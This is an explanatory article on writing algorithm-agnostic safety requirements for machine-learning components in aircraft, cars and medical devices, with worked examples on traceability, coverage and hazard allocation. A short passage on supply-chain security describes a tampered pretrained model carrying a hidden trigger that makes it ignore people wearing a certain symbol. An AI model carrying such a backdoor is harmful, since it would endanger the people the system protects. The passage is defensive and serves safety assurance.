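# Algorithm-agnostic requirements for machine-learning components in aerospace, automotive and medical safety-critical systems

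## Why learned components need requirements of their own

Aircraft, road vehicles and medical devices increasingly contain components that learn their behaviour from data. For example, engineers feed a program thousands of labelled pictures of runways, pedestrians or tumours, and the program adjusts its own settings until it labels new pictures tolerably well. Many products that use such components are safety-critical systems, which the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines as systems whose failure or malfunction can harm their users, the public or the environment. Its examples include flight controls, anti-lock brakes, ventilators and radiation therapy machines. The industries that make these systems have a long-established process for showing that they are safe enough to use, but it starts from written requirements and ends in tested code,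 and learned components fit poorly into it.

### What safety engineers mean by their terms

The National Academies count a system as safe when its risk is below what society tolerates for that use. Risk combines how often a harm happens with how bad it is. A safe system can therefore still carry some risk, and the tolerable level depends on the setting. For example, the same aircraft may be allowed more risk in military service than when it carries paying passengers.

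A requirement is a written statement of what a system must do, how well, and under what conditions, precise enough to check. For example, "The car shall stop from 100 km/h within 45 metres on a dry, level road" is a requirement, but "The brakes shall perform well" is too vague to check.

Engineers then have two jobs, validation and verification, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes in its guidance on aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Validation means checking that the requirements are complete and correct and, more broadly, that both the requirements and the finished component suit the real use. Verification means checking that the component meets the requirements. A brake can pass verification and still cause a death if its requirements fail to account for wet roads.

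Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules for its kind. The term fits aviation best, since carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles. Aviation authorities mostly do not tell companies how to build their products. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that the agencies recognise certain standards as acceptable, and each applicant agrees with the agency on which ones to use. A means of compliance is a method that a regulator accepts for showing that a rule is met. Many industries also ask for an assurance case (or safety case), a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

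### From a hazard to a line of code

Brakes are a good example of the conventional method because a worked safety analysis of them has been published. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) applies the early stages of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, to an ordinary car brake with anti-lock control. When a driver brakes so hard that a wheel begins to lock, the anti-lock function reduces the hydraulic pressure at that wheel until the wheel grips again.

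The first step is hazard analysis. The analysts asked whether each command from the control module or the driver would be dangerous if given too early, too late, for too long, too weakly, or not at all. They found 159 unsafe commands. In one, the module keeps releasing pressure after the wheel has regained its grip, so the car may swerve or stop too late. From this and a second analysis, they identified nine vehicle-level hazards, set eight safety goals to address them, and derived 198 functional safety requirements for the brake system and its parts. They also outlined eleven test scenarios, which Becker and colleagues describe as a small fraction of what a real programme might need.

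The study ends before software design, so the rest of the chain is an illustration with invented numbers. A system requirement might be: "The brake system shall begin restoring pressure at a wheel within 50 milliseconds of that wheel regaining grip." A software requirement below it might be: "When computed wheel slip falls below the threshold, the software shall command the release valve closed within one 5-millisecond cycle." A programmer writes a few lines of code that compare slip with the threshold and close the valve. A tester feeds in a simulated wheel-speed signal that brings slip below the threshold, then checks the command and its timing.

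Traceability connects all of this. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers link every requirement to the code that implements it, the tests that check that code and the results of those tests. The links also work in reverse, so an auditor can trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves, and the software should not contain code that serves no requirement.

The FAA's guidance gives the reason for traceability. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but a complex one has too many states. For complex systems, the FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. Traceability therefore provides evidence that testing cannot. A handful of tests on the brake software would prove very little without readable code. They are convincing because a reader can see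 from the code that it treats every slip value below the threshold alike.

### Three scales for how much rigour

Doing this with full rigour everywhere would cost too much, so each sector assigns its functions or products an integrity level based on the harm they could cause, and expects more work at higher levels.

Aviation uses development assurance levels A to E. The FAA's guidance sorts failure conditions by severity and sets an allowed probability for each class. Durand and colleagues show how the severity classes correspond to levels A to D. Level E covers functions with no effect on safety.

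| Level | Worst failure condition | Allowed average probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
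| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 |
| E | No safety effect | No limit |

The probabilities apply to failure conditions, while the letter governs how carefully people develop the software and hardware. Developers at level A review more, test more thoroughly and have independent colleagues check more of their work than at lower levels, but nobody measures whether the program has fewer than one bug per billion hours.

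The Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) for road vehicles runs from A (lowest) to D (highest), with a grade below A, called QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough. The grade depends on judgements of how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault matters, and how well the people involved could control the outcome. A hazard of the highest severity can therefore be rated ASIL A or even QM. Becker and colleagues add that the same hazard can be graded differently in different systems. Unintended swerving may rate lower as a brake fault than as a steering fault, because a driver with faulty brakes can presumably still steer.

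A medical device's class applies to the whole product and depends largely on its intended use. The United States has Classes I, II and III, and the European Union has I, IIa, IIb and III. A tongue depressor is in the lowest class in both systems, and an implanted pacemaker is in the highest. Manufacturers separately grade the software inside a device from A to C under the standard IEC 62304, with C the most demanding.

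These scales do not convert into one another. Level A is the highest level in aviation and ASIL A is the lowest lettered grade in cars, but the scales also differ in what they grade and how. In aviation, the severity of the effect sets the rigour. In cars, a deadly hazard can drop several grades because it is rare or easy to control. A medical class does not grade a function. An engineer who moves a component from a car to an aircraft therefore has to redo the hazard analysis.

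### How a model is trained and then run

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A deep neural network, the usual choice for interpreting images, has millions or billions of them. In supervised learning, people collect examples and label each with the right answer. A training program runs the examples through the model, scores the errors with a formula called the loss function, adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the score, and repeats the process many times. Developers set aside part of the data for tuning choices such as the size of the model, and another part for a final test on examples not used in development. Machine-learning practitioners call the tuning data the "validation set", but this use of "validation" is unrelated to the one above.

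After training, developers normally freeze the model's parameters and install it in the product, where it computes outputs but no longer learns. This stage is called inference. It often runs on much smaller hardware than training did, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that differences between the two environments can introduce subtle discrepancies. They also explain that a trained model gives consistent answers to similar inputs, although its outputs are commonly thought to be random. The logic behind those answers comes from correlations in the data and was not written by a person.

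### Where the chain breaks

Suppose the brake now responds to a camera as well as to the driver. A machine-learning component detects pedestrians in the camera images and requests emergency braking. Such a component is a bounded part of the system that contains one or more trained models and the data processing required to run them.

Engineers can still write requirements at the top of the chain, such as a system requirement against the hazard of failing to brake for a pedestrian. The bottom of the chain also more or less still works, since the code that runs a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition, which a tester can check like any other code. The problem is the software requirements in between, which at the usual level of detail would have to describe what a pedestrian looks like in every posture, coat and kind of light. Nobody can write that. This is a large part of why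 engineers use machine learning for such jobs, so some of the difficulty comes from the task and would remain with any technology. Labelled pictures take the place of the missing specification, and the network's parameters take the place of the code that would have been written from it.

Durand and colleagues give three reasons why the model's parameters do not trace back to requirements. First, there are millions of them, and which ones matter varies with the input, so nobody can follow the effect of a single parameter on the output. Second, they are learned from examples, whereas the numbers in a conventional flight controller come from physics or from a requirement. Third, the model builds intermediate representations of the image that people cannot interpret by inspecting them.

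Conventional systems also contain numbers that nobody derived from a requirement. A brake controller, for example, may hold a table of tyre grip that engineers filled in from track tests. This makes the boundary between conventional and learned components less sharp than it first appears. But an engineer can say which surface and speed each entry in the table describes, and can notice if the value is absurd, whereas no one can do this for any one of the millions of parameters in a pedestrian detector.

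Structural coverage, one of the main measures used in testing conventional software, also doesn't work for neural networks. It is the share of the code that the tests have exercised, and an unexercised branch means that a test is missing or that the code has no purpose. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can give 100% coverage, so the figure can't distinguish thorough testing from minimal testing.

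A learned component can also be wrong without having a defect. If the brake software leaves the valve open too long, someone can find and fix the faulty line, but a pedestrian detector may miss a person even when every part of it works as built. Training rarely drives the loss to zero, and even zero loss on the training data does not guarantee correct results on new images. The National Academies compare a 5% error rate, which is excellent on a well-known test of labelling photographs, with the failure rates below one in a billion required for critical subsystems, and judge the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

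The comparison is rough because the first figure counts errors per picture and the second is a failure rate for a whole subsystem. A car's camera captures the same pedestrian in many successive frames, and other sensors may detect what it misses. The surrounding design can also reduce the reliability required of the model. In a notional hazard analysis for an autonomous aircraft, Durand and colleagues rate a missed runway as only major (level C) and allow one in 10,000 approaches, because conventional safety layers bound and monitor the model's output. Still, the comparison shows that a learned component has an error rate that someone must state, measure and design around, and the conventional chain has no obvious place to record it.

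### The aviation committee's statement of concerns

Aviation has the most careful account of the mismatch. In 2019 two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence (G-34 at SAE, WG-114 at EUROCAE). Its first task was to check whether the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware are compatible with machine learning. The committee's findings were published in April 2021 as a statement of concerns, which SAE International issued as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and EUROCAE as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021).

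*Development and Assurance guidelines for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment* (2025), a presentation to the FAA from SAE International and EUROCAE, summarizes the problem by contrasting two kinds of engineering. In knowledge-based engineering, people work from requirements and models and create designs for other people to read and audit, and the source code traces to functional requirements. In data-driven engineering, people cannot directly understand the model's complex design, and a machine produces the low-level design, which does not trace directly to functional needs.

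Other concerns include whether the training data are complete, correct and representative, how to find unintended behaviour, and how to connect a component with probabilistic performance to neighbouring components designed on deterministic assumptions.

Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the document as concluding that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own. EUROCAE had announced it in stronger terms, as an analysis of why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for artificial intelligence. The milder wording fits the committee's later work better, because its planned standard, ED-324/ARP6983, leaves the existing software and hardware standards as they are and adds a layer for the learned part. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324/ARP6983 as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

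### What there is left to specify

If nobody can write requirements for the inside of the model, engineers have to write them for things they can still check, such as the data and the component's measured behaviour. Durand and colleagues observe that tracing a parameter to a requirement would mean tracing the examples that shaped it, so some of the scrutiny once applied to code has to be applied to the data. For behaviour, engineers have to specify how often the component may be wrong, over which conditions, and with what margin.

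There is disagreement about whether that is enough without examining the model's inner workings. Durand and colleagues argue that it is, because there are too many architectures, changing too fast, to certify one by one, and a rule that allowed only interpretable models would give up much of the safety benefit. They think understanding the inner layers helps with debugging but is not necessary for the certification argument. The European aviation regulator, EASA, expects more. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it wants developers and certifiers to have enough technical insight to trace and justify a model's behaviour, and to add safety measures where full insight is not possible.

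Durand and colleagues argue for the black-box position in the case of a runway detector with conventional safety layers around it, where it is easier to accept than for a model with direct authority over the controls. Supporters and opponents of the position both need requirements on data, on performance and on what happens when the model is wrong, and none of these depends on the type of model. A framework published in March 2026 sorts such requirements into nine areas.

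## The nine requirement areas and what "algorithm-agnostic" means

*AI Requirements Framework* (Williams, 2026) lists the nine areas in the table below. Kevin Williams, who gives NASA as an affiliation, develops the framework under the name Safety Critical Labs and published version 1.0 on 14 March 2026 on Zenodo, a repository for research papers and software. The framework is meant to cover failures that existing software engineering standards do not address. Williams describes it as algorithm-agnostic and applicable to aerospace, cars, medicine and other safety-critical fields.

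Only the headings are public, because only users with access can open the files of version 1.0. The right-hand column therefore gives the failure that each term ordinarily refers to, with invented examples, and not Williams's definitions. Zenodo also lists a newer version, so the headings may have changed.

| Area | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| AI-1 Data partitioning and classification | The same pictures turn up in training and in the final test, so the test result looks better than it should |
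| AI-2 Bias | The component works worse for some groups or conditions, e.g. a skin-cancer detector that misses tumours on dark skin |
| AI-3 Test coverage | The tests leave out conditions in which the component fails, e.g. low sun on a wet runway |
| AI-4 Continuous validation | Accuracy falls after release because the world changes, e.g. electric scooters appear on the streets |
| AI-5 Hallucination prevention | The component confidently produces something with no basis in its input, e.g. a report of a nodule that is not in the scan |
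| AI-6 Out-of-distribution detection | The component treats an unfamiliar input as if it were a familiar one |
| AI-7 Adversarial robustness | Someone alters the input on purpose, e.g. with a printed pattern that hides a person from the detector |
| AI-8 Explainability | Nobody can tell why an output was wrong, so nobody knows what to fix |
| AI-9 Human-AI teaming | People trust the component too much or too little, or cannot take over in time |

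The headings are ambiguous. "Data classification", for example, could mean labelling data for training or grading it by sensitivity, as in information security. The areas also overlap. If a detector misses a wheelchair user at dusk, the cause may be bias, because the training data contained few wheelchair users, but better test coverage or a check for unfamiliar inputs might also have caught the problem. Some headings name a failure, such as bias, while others name an activity, such as continuous validation. The list works best as a reminder for engineers to check that the requirements deal with each area, but they should not expect every requirement to belong under exactly one heading.

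The framework is neither a consensus standard nor NASA policy, despite Williams's affiliation with NASA. A consensus standard requires a committee of companies and other interested parties to agree on the text, as the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is trying to do for aircraft. A document of this kind would be useful, since the National Academies found that new standards and testing methods are still needed, both across industries and within each one. But a company can't yet use the framework as evidence, because it can't show that it complies with nine headings.

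### How the list compares with NASA's guidance

Comparing the list with NASA's public guidance on the same subject shows what the list includes and omits. That guidance, *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, is Topic 8.25 in NASA's software handbook. NASA describes the handbook as practical guidance for meeting its software rules, so projects are not required to follow Topic 8.25. The binding rules are in NPR 7150.2, whose current edition took effect in March 2022 and expires in March 2027 (NASA, 2022).

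Topic 8.25 has ten sections of expectations. The table sets each beside the nearest of Williams's headings.

| Section of Topic 8.25 | What it asks projects to do | Nearest heading |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Evaluation | Set success criteria before release, with thresholds stated as probabilities, and keep measuring in use | Test coverage; continuous validation |
| 6.2 Data lifecycle and drift | Document the source of every dataset; set thresholds for detecting drift and for retraining | Data partitioning, in part; continuous validation |
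| 6.3 Security | Verify where models came from, sign files cryptographically, and stage attacks on the system | Adversarial robustness, in part |
| 6.4 Safety engineering | Write a safety case covering hazards, mitigations, operating conditions and remaining risk; monitor at runtime | None, except that hallucination is one of the hazards |
| 6.5 Uncertainty | Show confidence, and decline to answer or call a person when it is low | Hallucination prevention |
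| 6.6 Human oversight | Set the limits of the system's authority; measure how often people override it | Human-AI teaming |
| 6.7 Architecture | Build separate modules with defined interfaces, so that a team can swap a model or go back to the old one | None |
| 6.8 Documentation and traceability | Keep versions of all data, settings and results, so that a team can recreate the model | Explainability, in part |
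| 6.9 Continuous change | Budget for monitoring and retraining; plan how to retire models | Continuous validation, in part |
| 6.10 Data quality | Check that data are accurate, complete, consistent, timely, relevant and representative | Bias; data partitioning, in part |

The table depends on judgement, because a heading can be read broadly or narrowly, but some differences are clear. Williams gives out-of-distribution detection its own area, whereas NASA mentions unpredictable behaviour on novel inputs as a source of harm but has no section on detecting them. The drift monitoring in section 6.2 is not a substitute, because it looks for a change across many inputs over time, while a car must detect a single strange object immediately. NASA also says little about data partitioning, beyond a line in its list for managers that validation must use data outside the training and test sets. None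 of the ten sections is devoted to explainability, although the same list calls it required.

NASA's Topic 8.25 also covers a wider range of technology than a safety engineer usually needs, including language models, systems that look up documents before they answer, and agents that use software tools on their own. Much of its advice about prompts and document retrieval does not apply to a component that finds pedestrians in camera images.

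### What the nine headings do not name

The most important omission is hazard allocation, or deciding which hazards the component must help prevent and how much of the tolerable risk it may account for. All nine areas depend on a number from hazard allocation. For example, nobody can judge whether a detector has enough test coverage without knowing how often it may miss a pedestrian, which depends on what the radar and the driver can reliably catch. Durand and colleagues took their allowance for missed runways from a hazard analysis of the whole aircraft, and could not have got it by studying the detector alone.

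The headings also omit the operational design domain, the stated set of conditions under which the component is meant to work. These conditions are the obvious basis for measuring a learned component's test coverage, and bias also has to be judged against them. Poor detection in snow is a serious gap for a car sold in Norway, but perhaps no gap at all for a campus shuttle in Singapore.

Supply-chain security concerns attacks on the component before anyone installs it. Developers often start from a model someone else trained, and an attacker could tamper with that model so that it ignores anyone wearing a certain symbol. Adversarial robustness usually means resistance to hostile inputs to a finished model, and tests for it could easily miss such a hidden trigger. NASA therefore asks projects to verify the origin of models and to plan how to respond if one is compromised.

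Configuration control means knowing exactly which version of everything is in the product. For learned components, this has to include datasets and model parameters as well as code. If a hospital reports a missed tumour, the manufacturer must be able to find the exact model that read the scan and the datasets used to develop it. Retirement means taking a component out of use. A car may stay on the road for fifteen years, long after its maker has stopped collecting data for that camera, so somebody has to decide in advance when the pedestrian detector is too out of date to keep using.

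Williams may have left these five out because the framework is meant to add what existing standards lack, and hazard analysis and configuration control are long-established parts of safety engineering. The restricted files may also cover some of them under other headings. The first explanation is less convincing for configuration control of data, because older software standards were written when there was no reason to treat a folder of photographs as part of the design. A team that used only the nine headings as its checklist would miss things that could kill people, so it should add these five.

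### NASA's position on safety-critical use

NASA recommends that, until agency policy changes, projects keep AI out of safety-critical applications unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls. On the same page, however, NASA says "You can use AI as safety critical code" if the project develops and vets a plan for development, training and testing. The project must also explain why it is using AI and whether anything else will check the AI's actions before they take effect. NASA also tells managers that "no provable means yet exists to certify AI/ML for safety-critical roles", so people must keep oversight and someone independent must verify the work.

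These statements differ more in tone than in substance. All of them allow safety-critical use, but only with a written justification. The main difference is that the opening recommendation requires approval by an authority, while the later passage can be read as letting the project vet its own plan. Requiring outside approval is the sensible reading, because it satisfies both and because it is hard for a team to see the gaps in its own argument.

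### What makes a requirement algorithm-agnostic

A requirement is algorithm-agnostic if people can state and check it without knowing what type of model meets it. Many older requirements already qualify. NASA's *Safety-Critical Software Design Requirements* requires software to start in a known safe state and an operator to take at least two independent actions to override a software function. A tester can check both from the outside, whether the software contains a neural network or hand-written code. Embedded Computing Design's *Mitigating AI/ML Risks in Safety-Critical Software* describes an international scheme that sorts medical software into four risk categories by its intended use and the consequences of failure, regardless of the method used to create it.

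Other statements look neutral but apply only to some kinds of model. According to NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems*, AI systems "continue to learn and evolve" after deployment and therefore need continuous testing. Frozen models do not learn after deployment, so a requirement to "retest the component each time it updates itself" would never apply to them, and the manufacturer could comply by doing nothing. A frozen model still needs checking in service because the streets around it change. "The manufacturer shall compare accuracy in service with accuracy at release every three months" covers both frozen models and those that keep learning.

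Engineers can make a requirement neutral by constraining the component's observable behaviour, the data that go into it, or the process by which people develop it. To see how these differ, take a requirement that depends heavily on one kind of model:

> The component shall request emergency braking only when the network's softmax score for "pedestrian" exceeds 0.9.

Softmax is a calculation at the end of many neural networks. It turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the raw scores are 4 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "background", the softmax score for "pedestrian" is about 0.94, so the car brakes.

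The requirement is presumably meant to stop the car from braking for shadows and posters, but its wording does not guarantee that. A retrained network might produce raw scores twice as large for the same image. It would rank the three answers in the same order, but its softmax score for "pedestrian" would be above 0.99. A threshold of 0.9 can therefore be strict for one network and lax for another. Some other types of model have no softmax score.

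**Constraining behaviour.** "Within the operational design domain, the component shall request emergency braking with nothing in the vehicle's path no more than once per 100,000 km. It shall request braking for at least 99.9% of pedestrians who are in the path and within 40 metres." The second sentence is necessary because a component that never brakes would satisfy the first. A tester checks both by running the component on recorded or real driving and counting. (The numbers here, and in the next two versions, are invented.)

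A requirement can constrain the data: "The training data and the test data shall each contain at least 5,000 images of every object that the hazard analysis lists as easily mistaken for a person, spread across daylight, darkness and rain. Two people shall label each image independently." A tester can check this by examining the datasets, without running the model.

**Constraining process.** "The developer shall choose the threshold for requesting braking using the tuning data only, shall record the rates of false and missed requests at each threshold considered, and shall obtain an independent reviewer's approval before the final test. The developer shall repeat these steps after any retraining." An auditor checks the records.

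Of the three, only the behavioural version limits how often the car does the wrong thing. A developer could collect all the images, follow every step of the process and still produce a poor detector. But the behavioural version takes a lot of driving to check. To be 95% confident that the true rate of false braking is no worse than one in 100,000 km, a tester would need to drive about 300,000 km without a false request. The result also can't be trusted unless the data and the process were sound. If the test images came from the same journeys as the training images, or if the developer kept adjusting the threshold until the final test came out well, the measured rate will be lower than the true rate. A safety-critical component therefore usually needs all three kinds of requirement. The behavioural one supports the safety claim, and the other two help make the measurement reliable.

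A developer who starts from a model that another company trained may have no access to the original data and no way to show what was in it. The data requirements are just as easy to state in that case, but nobody can check them fully.

### Testing the idea on hallucination

"Hallucination" mostly refers to errors of generative models, which produce text or images. A language model that summarises a patient's notes may add an allergy that the notes do not mention, in the same fluent style as the rest. NASA lists safeguards including confidence indicators, rules for declining to answer, checks that the model's answers are consistent when it generates more than one, and "retrieval grounding", which means giving the model relevant documents on which to base its answer.

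Some of these make little sense for a pedestrian detector. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, notes that a frozen model on suitable hardware may be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. Running such a detector five times on the same image would give five identical outputs even if they were wrong, so a consistency check would always pass and provide no evidence that the output is correct. Retrieval grounding has no obvious equivalent, since there is no document to consult about whether someone is standing in the road.

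The underlying failure does occur in other types of model. A detector can report a pedestrian with high confidence where there is only a shadow, and NASA uses the broader phrase "confidently wrong outputs" when it explains why AI can cause harm. A neutral requirement could therefore be: "Of the outputs to which the component assigns a confidence of 95% or more, no more than 5% shall be wrong." This works for a neural network, a set of decision trees or a language model, provided the component reports a confidence. That condition is a requirement on the component's interface, and developers can add a confidence figure to most types of model.

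How the requirement is checked depends more on the algorithm. For the detector, a tester compares each output with a labelled image and counts the mistakes. A page of free text may contain thirty claims, some of them right but misleading, and a doctor has to decide which are mistakes before a tester can count them. So AI-5 belongs in an algorithm-agnostic list only if Williams uses "hallucination" to mean confident error in general, because the narrower sense applies only to some components.

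### Testing the idea on structural coverage

Structural coverage is a harder case. NASA's *Code Coverage for Safety Critical Software* requires all safety-critical software to reach 100% on a measure called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. This means that the tests exercise every way into and out of the code and every outcome of each decision, and show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. NASA gives an example in which software applies an emergency brake if a sensor reading is above a threshold and the override switch is off. Three tests are enough:

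1. The reading is high and the override is off, so the brake activates.
2. The reading is low and the override is off, so the brake does not activate.
3. The reading is high and the override is on, so the brake does not activate.

Comparing tests 1 and 2 shows the effect of the sensor, and comparing tests 1 and 3 shows the effect of the switch. The gap between MC/DC and testing every combination grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC may need as few as eleven tests. The measure matters because untested conditions have had serious consequences. NASA attributes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to an untested condition that shut down the descent engines too early.

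The code that runs a typical neural network contains very few decisions. In many networks, the main one is whether to replace a negative result with zero. A single picture will usually make that decision go both ways thousands of times, which explains the full coverage from one test case that Bezzecchi and colleagues warned about. When full coverage is impossible, NASA expects developers to document the gap and assess the risk. But a team testing a neural network could report 100% coverage after one picture, and then it would not have to document a gap or explain how little the result proves.

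In Topic 8.25, NASA tells managers that traditional code coverage does not apply and that they need to show instead that each component of a neural network affects the outputs. This resembles the independent-effect requirement in MC/DC. But it is specific to neural networks, and it is weak evidence even for them, because a neuron can affect the output by making it worse.

Decision trees behave differently. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, which a training program can learn from data. If a programmer writes the learned tree as ordinary "if" statements, full MC/DC requires tests that reach every branch, and a branch that no input can reach shows up as a fault. If the programmer instead stores the tree as a table of numbers and writes a short loop to read it, a few tests can achieve 100% coverage, and most of the tree could go untested. The coverage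 figure therefore depends on how the programmer codes the model as well as on the type of model.

A neutral replacement would count operating conditions: "The test data shall contain at least 200 images for every combination of lighting, weather and pedestrian posture in the operational design domain." Like structural coverage, this can reveal missing tests, but it cannot reveal behaviour that serves no requirement. A detector may have learned to ignore people next to a certain brand of van, and a list of conditions will not expose that unless it includes the van. There may be no fully neutral way to look for unintended behaviour, since methods that search inside a model depend on its internal structure.

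### Neutral requirements, specific evidence

In both tests, the requirement carried over to a new model better than the evidence did. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) describes a similar difficulty for neural networks, a "semantic gap" between high-level requirements and low-level network representations. For example, a requirement may mention pedestrians, but the network contains only numbers, so any method of connecting the two will depend on how that network represents a pedestrian.

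A practical approach is to write the requirement in neutral terms and, below it, a separate plan for the evidence that suits the chosen model. If the team later replaces a neural network with decision trees, the requirement stays the same, but the team has to revise the plan and rerun the tests. This limits one benefit NASA hopes for in section 6.7, where it wants replacing models to become routine. Well-defined interfaces can make installing a new model routine, but in a safety-critical product, the evidence for the old model will not cover the new one.

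In aviation, EASA has proposed rules that do not depend on the technology, while the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 covers only certain learning techniques.

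## Turning hazards and operating conditions into measurable requirements

To decide how often a detector may miss an obstacle, engineers start with the harm a miss could cause and work down to the component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a method for this, developed at the University of York. AMLAS has six stages, which run from defining the component's role in safety to deploying the trained model. Its first two stages, together with the system safety analysis that feeds them, come down to five steps:

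1. Name the hazard and state how often it is tolerable.
2. Trace how a wrong output from the component could lead to the hazard.
3. Work out how often the component may give that wrong output, allowing for everything else that could prevent the harm.
4. State the conditions in which the component has to achieve this.
5. Write requirements for the component's performance and for its robustness to variation in those conditions.

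Engineers often have to go back a step. For example, the answer to step 3 depends on how often the system meets an obstacle, which depends on where and when it operates. Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning in which developers freeze the model before release.

### From a hazard to a permitted miss rate

A hypothetical driverless shuttle carries passengers around a campus. A learned obstacle detector triggers the brakes based on camera images, and a separate laser scanner with conventional software can also trigger them. The hazard is that the shuttle hits a person or object in its path, and the tolerable rate is once in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). AMLAS lists several sources for such a figure, including the record of an existing system, a safety standard, and the judgement of experts and users who know the setting.

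The detector can contribute to a collision by reporting nothing, by reporting too late, or by putting the obstacle in the wrong place. It makes sense to count all three as misses, so a miss here means that the detector gives no usable report while the shuttle can still stop. If the detector reports an obstacle that isn't there, the shuttle can brake hard and make a standing passenger fall, which is a different hazard that needs its own limit.

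The collision rate is then a product of three numbers:

> collisions per hour = encounters per hour × share of encounters the detector misses × share of those misses in which the other safeguards also fail

The shuttle meets an obstacle once in ten hours, or 0.1 times per hour, and the laser scanner fails once in 100 demands. If *m* is the share of encounters that the detector misses, 0.1 × *m* × 0.01 must not exceed the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so *m* can be at most 10⁻⁴, or 1 missed encounter in 10,000. Demonstrating this would take about 30,000 test encounters without a miss.

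This calculation does not depend on the type of model. AMLAS requires this at the allocation stage, where the requirement has to hold "regardless of the technology later deployed". The allowed miss rate depends on the rest of the shuttle. Without the laser scanner, the detector could miss only 1 encounter in a million. The example also assigns the whole tolerable collision rate to missed obstacles. If half of that rate had to cover brake faults and other causes of collision, the detector could miss only 1 encounter in 20,000.

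AMLAS also lets engineers count human supervision of the component as a safeguard, but it warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. An attendant who has watched the shuttle brake correctly for six months may be slow to press the stop button, so the analysis should not assume the reaction time of someone who expects trouble. Similarly, the error rates permitted in cancer screening depend on how closely a doctor checks each result.

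### When the safeguards fail together

The shuttle calculation assumes that the laser scanner fails independently of the detector. The figure of 1 in 100 describes the scanner over all encounters, but the formula needs its failure rate in the encounters that the detector misses. If the same conditions defeat both devices, the second figure is higher and the detector has to be better:

| How often the scanner fails when the detector has missed | Permitted miss rate for the detector |
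|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (independent) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Always | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Fog is a shared cause of failure because it can obscure a camera's view and scatter a laser beam. Suppose 1 encounter in 100 happens in dense fog. The scanner fails in half of those encounters and in 1 in 200 of the others, which averages about 1 in 100. The detector misses 1 encounter in 10,000 overall, but half of its misses happen in fog. Both devices meet their average figures, yet the scanner now fails in about a quarter of the encounters that the detector misses, so the collision rate is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 25 times the tolerable rate.

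The designers could require a better detector, add a radar that works in fog, or keep the shuttle out of fog. The last option works only if the shuttle parks when there is fog. If it switched off the detector and drove on, it would rely on a scanner that fails half the time in fog.

### Stating the operating conditions

Excluding fog is a decision about the operational design domain, a concept that EASA has adapted from the car industry for learned components. A useful domain specifies parameters with ranges, because "normal weather" is too vague to test.

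Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), wrote such a domain for a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The system, PYCASX, advises pilots how to manoeuvre when another aircraft is on a collision course. It uses neural networks because they take up much less memory than the tables of precalculated advice they replace. One component gives vertical advice and another gives horizontal advice, and each has its own domain. These are some of the entries for the vertical component:

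| Parameter | Range or value |
|---|---|
| Flight rules | Instrument or visual |
| Type of the other aircraft | Airplane |
| Vertical speed of each aircraft | −5,000 to 5,000 feet per minute |
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −10,000 to 10,000 feet |
| Time until the aircraft are too close | 0 to 60 seconds |
| Vertical speed one's own aircraft must be able to reach | At least 2,000 feet per minute |
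| Pilot's reaction time | 0 seconds |
| GPS error | None |

Werner and colleagues checked whether each of the whole system's operating conditions mattered to the component. The system operates between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but the vertical component needs only the difference in height between the two aircraft. The 10,000-foot limit on that difference follows from other conditions, since two aircraft closing vertically at 5,000 feet per minute each would cover that distance in 60 seconds.

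The system's domain also lists exclusions, such as adverse weather. In an excluded condition, the operator must not use the system or must switch it off, according to the 2025 preprint of the paper. Any condition not mentioned in the table is assumed to have no effect on the system, and the developers must confirm that assumption later.

Each entry in the table needs scrutiny, as the reaction time of zero shows. Werner and colleagues chose zero to match earlier research, but no pilot reacts instantly, and an aircraft descending at 5,000 feet per minute loses 250 feet during a three-second delay. Taken literally, the table describes a component that was not designed for use with real pilots.

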